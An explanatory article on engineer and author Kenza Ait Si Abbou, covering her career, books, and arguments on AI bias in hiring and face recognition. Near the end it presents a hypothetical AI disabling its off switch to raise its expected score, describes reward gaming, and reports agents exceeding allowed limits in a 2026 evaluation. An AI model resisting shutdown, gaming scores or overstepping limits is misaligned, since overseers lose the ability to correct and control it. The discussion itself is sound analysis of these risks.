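# Kenza Ait Si Abbou: engineer, technology manager and author on AI

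## Education, career and awards

Kenza Ait Si Abbou is a Moroccan-born engineer, technology manager and author who has spent most of her working life in Germany. She runs Scailers, a consultancy that advises companies on artificial intelligence (AI). She has also written three German-language books that explain AI and robots to readers without technical training. She previously managed robotics and AI work at Deutsche Telekom, Germany's largest telecommunications company, directed a department at IBM and sat on the executive board of the logistics company Fiege. Her full surname is Ait Si Abbou Lyadini, and both forms appear in print.

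### Education and first jobs

Ait Si Abbou was born in 1981 and finished school in Fès in 1999 with a leaving certificate in the science branch, according to Droemer Knaur's *Die Menschenversteher*, the press sheet for her third book. She has said she chose her degree for pragmatic reasons. She had liked mathematics and physics since childhood, and engineers were in high demand. She went to Spain to study electrical engineering and telecommunications. According to the publisher, she studied in Valencia and Barcelona, but according to African Shapers' *Kenza Ait Si Abbou* (2021), a profile with a long interview, her degree is from the University of Valencia and she went to Barcelona to work.

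Ait Si Abbou then earned a master's degree at a university of applied sciences in Berlin. The press sheet gives the year as 2099, presumably a slip for 2009. Biographies differ on the subject. Startupnight's *Kenza Ait Si Abbou Lyadini* lists project management, Rise of AI's *Kenza Ait Si Abbou* lists business engineering, and Leading Minds' *Kenza Ait Si Abbou Lyadini* lists industrial engineering. The last two are common translations of *Wirtschaftsingenieurwesen*, a German degree that mixes engineering with business administration. Such degrees usually include project management, so all three may well describe the same course.

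During her engineering studies, she took a course on neural networks, a form of machine learning in which software derives its rules from example data instead of relying on a programmer to write every rule. In the course, she saw how these networks could help diagnose breast cancer. "My vision and motivation changed as a result," she said in an interview.

Breast cancer diagnosis illustrates the difference well. Suppose a hospital has measurements from several hundred tissue samples, such as the size of the cell nuclei and how irregular their outlines are, and a pathologist has marked each sample as benign or malignant. A programmer working in the ordinary way would ask doctors for a rule and write it into the program, such as reporting a malignancy if the nuclei exceed a certain size. But doctors weigh many signs at once and often can't express how they do it in numbers.

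With a neural network, the programmer starts from arbitrary numbers and lets the examples correct them. The simplest building block multiplies each measurement x by a weight w, adds up the products and a constant b, and squeezes the total into a value between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here σ is the squeezing function, and p is the estimated probability that the sample is malignant. The first estimates are worthless. But the software can compare each estimate with the pathologist's verdict and calculate how far off it was and in which direction each weight would have to move to shrink the error. It moves each weight slightly in that direction and repeats the procedure many thousands of times. A full network chains many of these blocks together, with each layer's outputs becoming the next layer's inputs, so it can capture combinations of signs that a single weighted sum cannot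 express. Finally, the engineers test the network on samples they held back.

Engineers call the examples training data. Nobody writes the final rule, which exists only as a long list of weights, and its quality depends heavily on the training data.

Ait Si Abbou also learned programming as a student, including how to program industrial robots. She compares it to learning a foreign language and says it is "not witchcraft" once the syntax is familiar. Her first jobs had less to do with programming. She spent three years developing hardware in Spain, then went to Shanghai, where she was living during the 2010 World Expo. She also studied Chinese in China. By 2018 she spoke seven languages fluently, according to Global Digital Women's *DFLA Magazin 2018*.

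### Deutsche Telekom, 2011 to 2021

In 2011 she joined T-Systems, a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary, in Berlin as an IT project manager, and she stayed for seven years in various posts. African Shapers credits her with designing Deutsche Telekom's new network architecture, the overall plan for how the parts of its network connect. Many engineers work on such a plan at a company of that size, so the claim probably means that she contributed to it. From 2012 she led an internal women's network alongside her job.

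She moved into AI in May 2018 as Senior Manager for Robotics and Artificial Intelligence in the group's IT department. Her team worked from Germany, Slovakia, Poland, Hungary and Russia. Deutsche Telekom reported that the team had a relatively high proportion of women, which she attributed to its Eastern European IT specialists. Other divisions of the group brought the team processes that took too much time. The team helped them find specific tasks for which robotics or AI software might be worthwhile, then built the software. "My job is to make other areas fit for digitization," she told Würz (2019) for an article on the company's website. She was also responsible for spreading knowledge of the subject across the group.

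The robots in her job title were mostly programs, and much of the work was robotic process automation, which uses software to carry out repetitive office steps by fixed rules. For example, a clerk may receive suppliers' invoices as spreadsheets and have to enter them in the accounting program. The clerk opens each file, copies the invoice number and amount into two fields on another screen, looks up the matching order and approves the payment if the sums agree. A software robot follows the same steps on the same screens. Its developer specifies which cell holds the amount, which field to paste it into, and what to do if the sums differ, which is usually to put the invoice in a queue for a person to check.

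A software robot that follows fixed rules needs no training data and is cheap and predictable, but it is also brittle. If a supplier moves the amount to another column, the robot stops or copies the wrong figure. Machine learning is useful where the input varies too much for fixed rules, as with scanned letters that each have a different layout. Ait Si Abbou's team offered both, so it could use fixed rules for the regular part of a process and machine learning, which is more demanding, for the rest.

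One of the team's AI projects was a prototype for recruiters that picked out phrases in job advertisements that might discourage some people from applying. The idea came from a programming contest for women that she initiated in 2018 and that filled up weeks in advance, as Deutsche Telekom reported in *First AI-Hackathon for women at Telekom* (2018).

On her personal website, *I am Kenza*, Ait Si Abbou Lyadini recalls that while promoting automation inside a large employer, she once explained on stage how robotic process automation could relieve people of tasks "not worth being executed by humans". Someone in the audience replied that the technology could replace them and asked what they would do then, which she could not answer. Her engineering studies had covered how to build an intelligent machine, she writes, but had not prepared her for that question. She began to concentrate more on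 how technology affects people's lives, and started a blog of conversations with experts in law, ethics, trade and technical standards whom she calls "digital responsibility champions".

### IBM, 2021 to 2023

In 2021 she moved to IBM. Her next employer gave her title there as Director Client Engineering, while Droemer Knaur wrote that she was responsible for selling AI products at IBM Germany. A British speaker agency's profile, *Kenza Ait Si Abbou Lyadini*, gives both the title and the sales role: "Director Client Engineering DACH at IBM (sales of AI products)". DACH stands for Germany, Austria and Switzerland.

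Client engineering is IBM's name for teams that build trial versions of software together with customers. An insurer, for example, might want to know whether software could sort its incoming claims. The answer depends on the insurer's own letters and computer systems, so IBM's engineers and the insurer's staff agree on one narrow task and build a rough version that works on real examples. If it does well, the insurer has a reason to buy the finished product.

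The two descriptions are compatible, since the daily work is engineering and its commercial purpose is to win orders. Startupnight describes her as a director responsible for the DACH market, which would mean running such teams in three countries and answering for the results of the trials, in working software and presumably also in sales. As in her previous job, she helped other people find a use for AI and built it with them, but they were now outside companies that could choose another supplier.

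### Fiege, 2023 to 2025

On 1 September 2023 she joined the executive board of Fiege, a family business in Greven, north-western Germany, that celebrated its 150th anniversary that year. Fiege provides contract logistics, which means it runs warehousing, packing and transport for other companies under long-term contracts. A fashion retailer that hands over its warehouse no longer employs the people who pick orders or check returns, but its online shop has to exchange data with the warehouse's software throughout the day. This is one reason information technology is important to a logistics company.

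She joined the executive board of the logistics group Fiege as Chief Technology Officer, becoming its sixth member. It was her first reported seat on an executive board. Fiege announced that she would take charge of the Digital Services business unit, the IT unit and a company-wide theme called "Data Driven Company". The role covered much more than AI, since the IT unit also had to keep the group's ordinary systems running. By the time she left, Fiege had more than 22,000 employees in 14 countries.

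She left the company on 31 May 2025, after 21 months. Fiege (2025) said the decision was mutual and that she wanted to work as an independent consultant. The announcement gave no further reason, but credited her with a modern technology organisation and the groundwork for the company's use of AI. Felix Fiege, one of the two chief executives, took over her responsibilities, and she was to keep supporting the company as an adviser.

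### Since 2025

After leaving her executive position, she founded Scailers, a consulting firm set up as a limited company under German law. She appeared as its head at a 2025 business event, as Digital X's *Kenza Ait Si Abbou* shows. Scailers helps executive teams draw up an AI strategy, prepares their organisations for the change, and supports them in taking AI beyond the first trials.

Ait Si Abbou hosts the podcast *AI and the Executive Table* for the same audience, senior executives and board members who have to make decisions about AI. She promises them "No hype. No theory." Apple's podcast directory lists two episodes.

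She has also taken on several outside roles. Creative Destruction Lab's *Kenza Ait* lists her in the AI stream of the lab's site in Doha, Qatar. The lab is a programme, begun at the University of Toronto, in which experienced business people coach young technology companies. Her title there is "Investigator", but she works as a mentor, advising founders and executives on AI adoption, leadership and responsible growth. According to the same profile, she teaches AI strategy in executive education programmes and serves on the economic advisory board of the Green group in the Bundestag, the German parliament. The source for the advisory board role is the lab's profile, not a statement by the parliamentary group. The British speaker agency also lists her as a member of the advisory board of KIDD, a project whose name stands for "AI in the service of diversity".

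### Books

Her books came out while she worked at Telekom and IBM. *Keine Panik, ist nur Technik* ("Don't panic, it's just technology"), published by Gräfe und Unzer in August 2020, is for adults who use phones, watches and booking sites every day without knowing much about the algorithms in them. It made the bestseller list of the news magazine *Der Spiegel*.

She then wrote a children's book, *Meine Freundin Roxy: Roboterzähmen leicht gemacht* ("My friend Roxy: robot taming made ..."), which Tulipan published in February 2022. Like her first book, it explains AI and robotics and argues for more diversity among the people who develop them.

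The third, *Menschenversteher*, is again for general readers. The title means roughly "those who understand people", and the book is about emotional AI, software that detects signs of human emotion and may imitate an emotional response. Droemer published it on 1 March 2023 as a 256-page hardback, priced at 20 euros in Germany. The publisher's press sheet ends with a page of text on the book's subject that ChatGPT generated in January 2023, weeks after OpenAI released the chatbot. The retailer jpc's catalogue lists the book as a nominee for the 2023 German business book prize. This nomination is the only honour on her list for a particular piece of writing.

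### Awards

Her first two awards came within a year of her move into AI and recognised both her job and her efforts to bring women into technology. In 2018 she won the Digital Female Leader Award in the IT-Tech category. The award is given to women in digital business by Global Digital Women, a network founded by the entrepreneur Tijen Onaran. The network's magazine for the ceremony praised her automation work at Telekom, her leadership of the women's network and the contest for women programmers. The award's *DFLA 2018* lists ten winners, including her, and 21 jury members. Most of the jury came from large companies, and one member, Elke Frank, was in charge of personnel development at Deutsche Telekom. Ait Si Abbou joined the jury the following year, according to the award's *DFLA 2019*.

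Ait Si Abbou won the Engineer Powerwoman Award in April 2019. Deutsche Messe, the company that organises the Hanover industrial fair, presents it each year at a careers congress for women. Hannover Messe's *WomenPower jury nominates three women for Engineer Powerwoman Award* (2023) says the award honours women who have made a special contribution to scientific and technical disciplines. *Hannover Accepting Nominations for Engineer Powerwoman 2020* (2020) specifies that, for that year's award, the contribution had to have advanced the nominee's own employer. Companies could nominate one candidate each, and the prize was worth 5,000 euros. In 2019 Ait Si Abbou beat two other finalists, and Würz reports that the audience's votes counted towards the jury's decision.

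The business magazine *Capital* included Ait Si Abbou in its "Top 40 under 40" for 2020, in the category for managers. *Capital* picks 40 people in each of four categories, 160 in all, according to a notice about another person on the list from Pforzheim University's *Leading as a Manager and Entrepreneur*. The magazine's stated aim is to find the most important young talents in business, politics, science and society. In 2021, the year she turned 40, the Munich bank HypoVereinsbank named her one of its "40 over 40". That same year, the business daily *Handelsblatt* called her a "thought leader in transformation", a title for people who drive change in business.

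Her most recent recognition dates from 2024. AIDAQ's conference biography, *Kenza Ait Si Abbou*, reports that the business platform DUP Unternehmer counted her among the 100 most important women in the sector of small and medium-sized companies. She was then on the board of Fiege, which is a large company, but Germans commonly use their word for the sector, *Mittelstand*, to include large firms that are still in family hands.

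## How machines learn prejudice

While building automation software at Telekom, Ait Si Abbou warned in talks and interviews that such software can pick up human prejudices without any programmer intending it. According to poco.lit.'s *Everyone shares the responsibility of reducing the unconscious bias in artificial intelligence*, she became aware of the problem at a "Women in AI" gathering and later gave a TED Talk about it. Engineers call this kind of prejudice bias, a systematic error in data or decisions that treats some groups worse than others.

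### The recipe and the data

Ait Si Abbou compares an algorithm to a recipe. In dotmagazine's *Unconscious Bias and AI* (2020), she uses the example of couscous, which requires ingredients that go together, the right utensils and a series of steps. A computer with such instructions can repeat a task every day without anyone thinking about it, or choose between options, such as spices for a dish.

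The recipe comparison suits robotic process automation better than machine learning. In machine learning, the software has to work out the recipe from finished dishes and what diners thought of them. If all the diners grew up in the same village, the recipe will suit that village's taste, and a cook who reads it may not notice.

Ait Si Abbou herself makes a similar distinction in *Künstliche Intelligenz braucht menschliches Bewusstsein* (2021), an interview in the housing industry magazine Wohnungswirtschaft heute. She says people consciously teach machines a task and how to solve it, but also teach them things unconsciously through the way they program and the data they choose. She compares this to bringing up children, who copy behaviour their parents never meant to pass on.

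Ait Si Abbou argues that machines learn prejudice from past human decisions. If recruiters preferred certain applicants, a system trained on their hiring records will reproduce that preference. The same happens with language. The editors of poco.lit. complained that free translation programs almost always turn the English word "scientist" into the masculine German *Wissenschaftler*. Ait Si Abbou replied that the programs had learned this from people, most of whom write that way.

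She then argues that a machine spreads a prejudice faster and further than a person could. A prejudiced judge is more dangerous than a prejudiced parent at her son's daycare, she says, because the judge has power over others. Software gains power because so many people use it, which she calls "a quantitative power". Hiring software is an example. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that virtually all of the 500 largest American companies use screening software from one supplier, Workday. An applicant can get away from one prejudiced recruiter by trying another company, but that may not help if both companies use the same prejudiced software.

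Finally, she points out that some systems keep learning after their release. Even if developers have removed the bias from a recruiting system, people still screen the new candidates, and the system learns from their choices who counts as qualified. "And that's where the bias comes in again," she said in the interview published by African Shapers. She concludes that society is just as responsible as the developers.

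This last step applies only to systems that keep training on new data. Many developers train a model, fix its weights and release it, so nothing users do changes the model until the developers train the next version. A company that retrains its hiring software every year on its latest hires creates the loop she describes. But even then, equal responsibility seems hard to defend, because the developers decide whether a system learns from its users, and most users don't know that it does. She concedes that people cannot consciously influence a machine if they don't know they affect it.

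### A hiring example

In an invented example, a company uses 1,000 old applications to train software that scores applicants for technical jobs. The men and women were equally qualified, but the recruiters hired men twice as often. Half of the women mentioned a women's club or team in their résumés.

| Applicants | Number | Hired | Share hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 800 | 240 | 30% |
| Women who mention a women's club | 100 | 15 | 15% |
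| Other women | 100 | 15 | 15% |

The developers delete the applicants' names and sex, hoping to make the software neutral. It can no longer tell the men from the women in the last row, so it finds 900 résumés without a women's club, of which 255 led to a job, or about 28%. Among the 100 résumés with a women's club, 15% did. Let x be 1 if a résumé mentions such a club and 0 if it doesn't. The weighted sum from the breast cancer example then fits these shares best with roughly these numbers:

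p = σ(−0.81x − 0.93)

For x = 0 this gives 28%, and for x = 1 it gives 15%. The software gave a negative weight to a detail that went along with rejection in the past, although nobody had programmed it to rate women as worse engineers or labelled which applicants were women. Engineers call such a detail a proxy.

The software can also make the old prejudice worse. If the company interviews only applicants who score above 20%, no woman who mentions a women's club will get an interview, whereas the recruiters had hired 15 out of 100 such women.

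If the recruiters had hired 30% of every group, the weight would have been zero, even though four in five applicants were men. A male majority among past hires does not by itself bias software that compares hired applicants with rejected ones. It can bias software that developers train only on successful applicants to look for similar people. Women's clubs would then be rare among the examples only because women were, and the software might mark them down even though the recruiters had been fair.

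### Amazon's recruiting software

Ait Si Abbou's main example in 2019 was an Amazon recruiting program, which she used to show that the fault may lie in the data rather than the algorithm. The story comes from *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* by the Reuters journalist Dastin (2018), who spoke to five anonymous people familiar with the project.

Amazon began building software to rate job candidates in 2014 and set up a team in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen people. They built 500 models for particular jobs and locations and taught each to recognise some 50,000 terms from past résumés. The software gave each candidate between one and five stars. The training résumés covered ten years, and most came from men.

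By 2015 Amazon had realised that the software was not rating men and women equally for technical jobs. The software marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It gave little weight to common programming skills but favoured verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured". The company made the programs neutral to the specific terms, but could not rule out that they would use other proxies. It disbanded the team by early 2017.

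The case supports her account of how machines learn prejudice, but it is weaker evidence that the software kept women from being hired. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", though it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The tool also had faults unrelated to sex. It often recommended unqualified people, and by the end its results were almost random, which was another reason Amazon gave up on it.

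### Face recognition

The 2019 Deutsche Telekom article that set out her case also stated that face recognition was 99% accurate for white men but only 75% for black women. She thought such products reached the market because they worked for white men, who usually tested them.

The article gave no source for its figures, but they are close to the results Buolamwini and Gebru reported in *Gender Shades* (2018). They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, had a dermatologist settle each person's skin type, and ran the pictures through commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The software was 99.2% to 100% accurate for lighter-skinned men, but 65.3% to 79.2% accurate for darker-skinned women. The figure of 75% is a fair round number, though two of the three products scored below it.

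However, the software in this test only had to classify a face as male or female, which is a different task from deciding whether two photographs show the same person. The figures therefore do not measure how often face recognition confused one black woman with another.

Her explanation of how such products pass their tests fits the results reasonably well. Overall accuracy was between 87.9% and 93.7%, which might look good enough to a buyer who never saw the results for each group. But Face++ was slightly more accurate on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, so not every product worked best for white men. Buolamwini and Gebru couldn't establish the cause because the companies did not disclose their training data. They did find that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% and 86.2% of two widely used sets of test photographs.

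Face recognition proper has improved a great deal since then. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests algorithms that companies submit, describes "broad durable gains" in accuracy in slides with data up to 2026, and warns of the risk of using old algorithms. Groups still differ in their rates of two kinds of error. As NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains, a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person, and often results from poor photography, such as too little light on dark skin. A false positive is a match between photographs of two different people, and can happen even when the photographs are excellent. One possible reason for higher false positive rates in some groups is that the training data contained too few of their faces.

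*Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, a 2025 experiment with artificial faces, found that false positive rates tended to be highest for black people, particularly black women, and were often lowest for white men. As image quality fell, this gap narrowed, but the gap in false negative rates widened, with higher rates for women and for black and Asian people.

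The harm from an error depends on how the system is used. A phone that fails to recognise its owner is a nuisance, but a false match in a police database can make an innocent person a suspect. By March 2026 there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after false matches, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. One of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

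### What she proposes

Ait Si Abbou wants companies to check the whole development process. They should first ask whether the developers chose the right data and whether it represents everyone the system will be used on. They should then ask whether the logic of the solution is neutral, whether the developers have tested the software enough, and whether the team can recognise its own biases. In the hiring example, a developer could test the software by scoring the same résumé with and without the women's club. For face software, a developer could report errors for each group separately, as Buolamwini and Gebru did.

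Ait Si Abbou told dotmagazine that ethics belongs in the design phase, as a minimum requirement and part of quality assurance. For this to happen, she added, companies would have to stop treating short-term profit as their main objective. The checks also have to continue after release, because a system that keeps learning can pick up a bias again.

Ait Si Abbou told Wohnungswirtschaft heute that data scientists already look for bias, but mostly in the form of correlations that make no sense. Such a check may well miss a correlation between women's clubs and rejection, because it makes sense to anyone who knows how the recruiters behaved. She therefore wants data scientists to learn about unconscious bias and the different forms of discrimination, and thinks AI can help find bias in data.

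Her best-known remedy is diverse teams, in which women and men of different ages, skin colours, sexual identities and social backgrounds work with anthropologists, psychologists, sociologists and linguists. She told Deutsche Telekom that companies shouldn't rely only on "white 25-year-old men in hoodies". She had recently objected when colleagues drew a chatbot as a shapely woman. She argued that virtual assistants exist to serve, so making them all female plays to a cliché.

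The interviewer objected that a diverse team at Amazon would have trained the software on the same records. "Perhaps," Ait Si Abbou replied, but she argued that such a team would have noticed sooner that the software was unusable, and that diverse teams tend to examine their data more closely beforehand.

### The women's hackathon and the job-advert tool

She tried to bring more women into such teams through her 2018 hackathon, where small groups had two days to build a piece of software. She helped announce it at that year's Startupnight conference, where she moderated a panel on women in AI. Giesemann reports in *What's wrong with our data?* that Ait Si Abbou said there that programmers often notice nothing until they have created "a sexist or racist monster".

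She invited only women for practical reasons. As a student in the electrical engineering laboratory, she had found it easier to ask one of the few other women questions, because the men sometimes gave her funny looks even when they didn't understand the subject either. She told vom Hofe, in *We want to make hackathons more attractive for women*, that she was not looking for a "feminine" solution and hoped the experience would also benefit mixed events.

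The hackathon took place in Berlin on 15 and 16 November 2018, with tasks on mobility, social media and diversity. Deutsche Telekom put the number of participants at around 50, but *Women in data hack for gender equality at HACK4Ladies Berlin* (2018), by Tableau, one of the supporting companies, gives 91. A team called A(I)thena won the first prize of 5,000 euros for a project on equal opportunities in job applications.

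Accounts of what the team built differ. Telekom described an app that prevents unconscious prejudice, and Tableau described a way to remove signs of gender from résumés. In the interview published by African Shapers, the interviewer said the winners had checked job advertisements for diversity. Telekom's later prototype examined job advertisements, but the company did not name the team behind the idea.

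The prototype was meant to flag wording such as "Assertive software engineer (m/f/d) wanted", which might put off women who see themselves as team workers. It addresses an earlier stage of hiring than the résumé idea. In the invented example, better advertisements might have brought in more than 200 women, but the recruiters would still have hired only 15% of them. Removing names from the résumés would have left the mentions of women's clubs. The tool also depends on the assumption that certain words discourage women, which is itself a generalisation about them. A company could test this assumption by rewording half of its advertisements at random and counting who applies.

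Telekom has since adopted Eightfold, a much broader AI-supported personnel system. Bargmann (2025) reports in *KI-unterstützte Prozesse im Personalmanagement* that the company introduced it because hiring took so long that outside applicants went elsewhere.

### Do diverse teams build fairer software?

In October 2019 Ait Si Abbou organised a second hackathon, this time for mixed teams, who analysed records of cyberattacks. According to Deutsche Telekom, she said it would show how diverse teams can often achieve better results than homogeneous ones. It could hardly show that, because no homogeneous teams took part.

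A field experiment by Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, provides a better test. About 400 AI engineers, most from a university training course and 60 of them freelancers, each wrote an algorithm to predict people's mathematics scores from the kind of information found in a job application. Each engineer then applied the algorithm to 20,000 new people whose real scores the researchers knew.

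The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four groups. One received training data that represented the population poorly, as real data often does, and another received data without this flaw. The other two received the flawed data and a reminder about bias, and one also got a plain-language guide to correcting it. To measure bias, the researchers had the algorithms score pairs of people who differed only in gender.

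Biased data was the main cause of biased predictions. Better data also made the engineers work harder, which accounted for a third of its benefit. The reminder improved accuracy mostly by making the predictions less erratic rather than less biased. The technical guide reduced bias among those who understood it, but most engineers did not follow it.

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women or members of minorities wrote less biased code. The same was true of engineers who showed little bias in a psychological test about gender and careers. But two male programmers were more likely to make similar errors, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's gave better results than averaging two men's.

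A little arithmetic explains why. Suppose two algorithms have errors that vary equally, with variance V, and that the correlation between their errors is r. The variance of their average is then

V(1 + r)/2

To take two invented figures, if the correlation between the two algorithms' errors is 0.8, averaging removes only 10% of the variance, but if it is 0.2, averaging removes 40%. But averaging doesn't reduce an error that both algorithms share. If flawed data leads both of them to underrate women by five points, their average will also underrate women by five points.

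The experiment therefore supports her view that the data is often the problem, and it offers accuracy as one good reason for mixed teams. It counts against the idea that women or minority programmers will produce fairer software just by being there. Her reply about Amazon made a more modest claim, which the experiment did not test. The engineers worked alone, so nobody could observe whether a mixed team spots a flaw sooner. The experiment also did not test whether sociologists or linguists would help.

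### Machines and minds

Ait Si Abbou admits that keeping a system free of bias is not easy, but calls it "certainly easier than getting bias out of people's heads". Recent audits of large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, make it possible to partly check this claim.

Gao and colleagues had 14 models act as hiring managers for about 6,000 real American job postings. The models received pairs of applicants who differed only in name and had to answer "yes" or "no" to a telephone interview for each applicant. The gender test covered 13 models, with 48,048 pairs each. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, accepted only the man in 1,750 pairs and only the woman in 827, an advantage for men of 1.92 percentage points. It gave both applicants the same answer in the other 95% of pairs.

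Ten of the 12 later models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points. The other two, Gemini-2.5-flash and GPT-5.4-mini, showed no clear gap. The results for race shifted similarly, with the 2023 model favouring white-sounding names and the later ones favouring black-sounding names or neither. Gao and colleagues suspect the cause is the extra training developers use to shape a model's behaviour, though they did not test this.

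This partly supports her claim. Bias in the models changed within about a year, while field experiments published in 2004 and 2022 both found that American employers preferred white-sounding names. But in most cases the developers seem to have replaced one bias with another, and a man rejected by a model because of his name has the same grounds for complaint as a woman rejected because of hers.

Other audits also tend to find a preference for women, but some do not. The research review in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) suggests that which gender is favoured may depend on how the researchers frame the task and on gendered language in the job description. If so, the wording of job advertisements could affect the software as well as the applicants.

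The bias may also depend on what a model is asked. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, with 120 real résumés. Overall, the models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and they generally rated women as better qualified. But most offered women less pay. The gap was under three cents on the dollar overall and 11 cents in the worst case.

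Gerszberg and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias by telling the models to evaluate everyone fairly and by asking them to give reasons. Neither worked reliably, and asking for reasons made the models up to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

Bias does seem much easier to measure in a machine than in a person, since no recruiter would read 48,048 pairs of nearly identical résumés. Removing bias is harder than measuring it, and an employer that checked its software only for bias in hiring could miss bias in pay.

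## Fear of AI and software that reads emotions

Ait Si Abbou wrote *Keine Panik, ist nur Technik* (2020) to reduce people's fear of AI, which she argues comes mostly from not understanding it. Biased hiring software, however, is a good reason to worry. In *Menschenversteher* (2023) she turned to emotional AI, which may unsettle people more because it deals with their feelings.

### The argument of *Keine Panik*

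Ait Si Abbou says that people fear the unknown. In an interview published by African Shapers, she says AI is especially unfamiliar because experts often explain one technical term with several others. Listeners may decide that AI has nothing to do with them, although they use it every day.

To show how often people use AI, Ait Si Abbou describes an ordinary day in her life. When she writes to a friend in Valencia, her phone switches to a Spanish keyboard and suggests the word for birthday. An app finds her a way across Berlin when the underground is disrupted. Her first mobile phone, in 1999, kept changing "Kenza" to "Kenya", but she had to make fewer corrections with each later model.

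She then argues that none of this is supernatural. In *Künstliche Intelligenz ist keine Magie* (2021), a press release from the careers fair herCAREER, she says that AI methods are "no magic" but consist of mathematics and certain rules. Her example in the book is the spam filter. Older filters searched the subject line for a word such as *Lottogewinn* ("lottery win") and moved every match to the spam folder. Spammers got around this by writing *Lottopreis* or *Lottoglück*. Newer filters consider many words in the whole message and learn which combinations suggest spam. The weighted sum from the breast cancer example could do this, with one x for each word, though she promises her readers an explanation without formulas.

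She also says that films give people the wrong picture. In her view, *Terminator* and *Her* assume that machines acquire consciousness and turn against humans, whereas real technology has no conscience, rebelliousness or emotions. (*Her* only partly fits this description, since its operating system leaves its user but attacks nobody.) *Terminator wird uns nicht retten* (2018), from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, makes the related argument that science fiction distracts from the ethical and legal problems AI already poses.

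Ait Si Abbou concludes that people who understand AI will lose their fear and can decide for themselves what to use. She wants readers to see that they are not victims of the technology companies.

### What she saw in workshops

Her evidence comes from workshops she gave to people without technical training. In the book she reports that their fear of AI was always smaller afterwards and that the *Terminator* images had gone. In 2021 she went further and told Wohnungswirtschaft heute that the fear was gone once participants saw that AI was mathematics and statistics. Some recognised methods from their university courses.

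The book opens with a workshop for children aged six to twelve, which she and a colleague organised with the Weizenbaum Institute and Stefania Druga, a researcher who studies how AI affects children. When asked whether Amazon's voice assistant Alexa was intelligent, all the children said yes, because it could answer all their questions. After they had played with robots and learned to program them, they were asked again and said no, and one explained, "Because I tell her what to do!"

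This shows that a short lesson can change what children believe about a machine. It is weak evidence about fear because, by her account, the children weren't afraid of the robots, which were small and cute. Their new explanation also fits a toy they had just programmed better than machine learning, where nobody writes the rules the system ends up following.

The adult workshops are more relevant, but she reports no measurements of fear before and after, no comparison group and no check on whether the effect lasted. People may also be reluctant to tell a friendly instructor that they are still afraid.

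She describes limits to her own claim about choice. Users can refuse marketing cookies, the small files that help advertisers follow them between websites, but some sites hide this option beneath a large green "accept" button. Users who reject the cookies a site needs to function can only leave. Travel sites can usually work out a visitor's city and district from the internet address, even if the visitor has refused to share a location.

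She also believes that such sites charged her more for flights to Valencia because she had searched for them before and used an Apple device. Her only evidence is that the price rose within a few days, but other people booking Easter flights could also have raised it. She writes that the algorithms keep learning about her and that she can do little about it. She often accepts a higher price because booking in an app takes less than two minutes. Understanding the system helps her make that choice knowingly but gives her little power over the price.

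### Loss of control without consciousness

An AI system can do harm without being conscious, by pursuing a goal in a way its makers did not intend. So while it is reasonable to tell people frightened by a film about a conscious machine that no such machine exists, they may still have reason to fear AI.

*Keine Panik* gives a harmless example in which a person takes the machine's place. A colleague's smartwatch awards points for movement, so he stays in his chair and waves his arm up and down. The makers wanted him to walk, but the watch measures arm movements. A machine-learning system can exploit the same kind of gap between what its developers want and what they measure, because training favours whatever raises the score.

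The problem becomes more serious if the system can affect whether people can stop it. Suppose it earns one point for finishing a task, and there is a 20% chance that its operators will switch it off first. Its expected score is 0.8 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch. Software that always picks the plan with the highest expected score will therefore disable the switch, without fearing death or hating anyone. The developers could deduct points for this, but they would have to anticipate it and every other plan with the same effect.

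This calculation does not show that real systems find or carry out such plans, but they do sometimes go far beyond what their developers allow. According to the independent evaluator METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) did so in July 2026 during a cybersecurity evaluation, apparently mainly to learn how it was scored.

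Some people who understand AI also fear it. In 2023 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In Profil's *Sind wir den Maschinen ausgeliefert* (2025), the digital ethics researcher Spiekermann says that some of those who raise the alarm have commercial interests or want attention. But ignorance is a poor explanation for Hinton's fear. Heil, introducing an interview with the science-fiction author Karl von Wendt, observes that politicians and the media increasingly debate uncontrollable AI, which was long a topic only for science fiction.

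Ait Si Abbou could fairly reply that even in *Keine Panik* she admits that AI carries risks. She says there should be nothing to fear if the people who program the machines do their job well, and then asks what doing it well means. Someone worried about loss of control could accept that condition and answer that nobody yet knows how to meet it reliably.

In *Interview with Kenza Ait Si Abbou* (2023), published by the German start-up investor HTGF, she said she could understand people's concerns because the humans involved don't always have the best intentions. She also warned that fierce competition and too much focus on profit lead companies to release technology too soon, so bias and privacy problems only become clear afterwards. She still thought people needn't fear the technology itself.

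That covers misuse and carelessness, and a company in a hurry is also more likely to overlook a badly chosen goal. But careful developers with good intentions can make the same mistake. People can teach a machine the wrong goal unconsciously, just as she says they pass on their prejudices.

### What emotional AI does

Ait Si Abbou told HTGF that emotional AI recognises human emotions and to a certain extent imitates people, but has no emotions itself.

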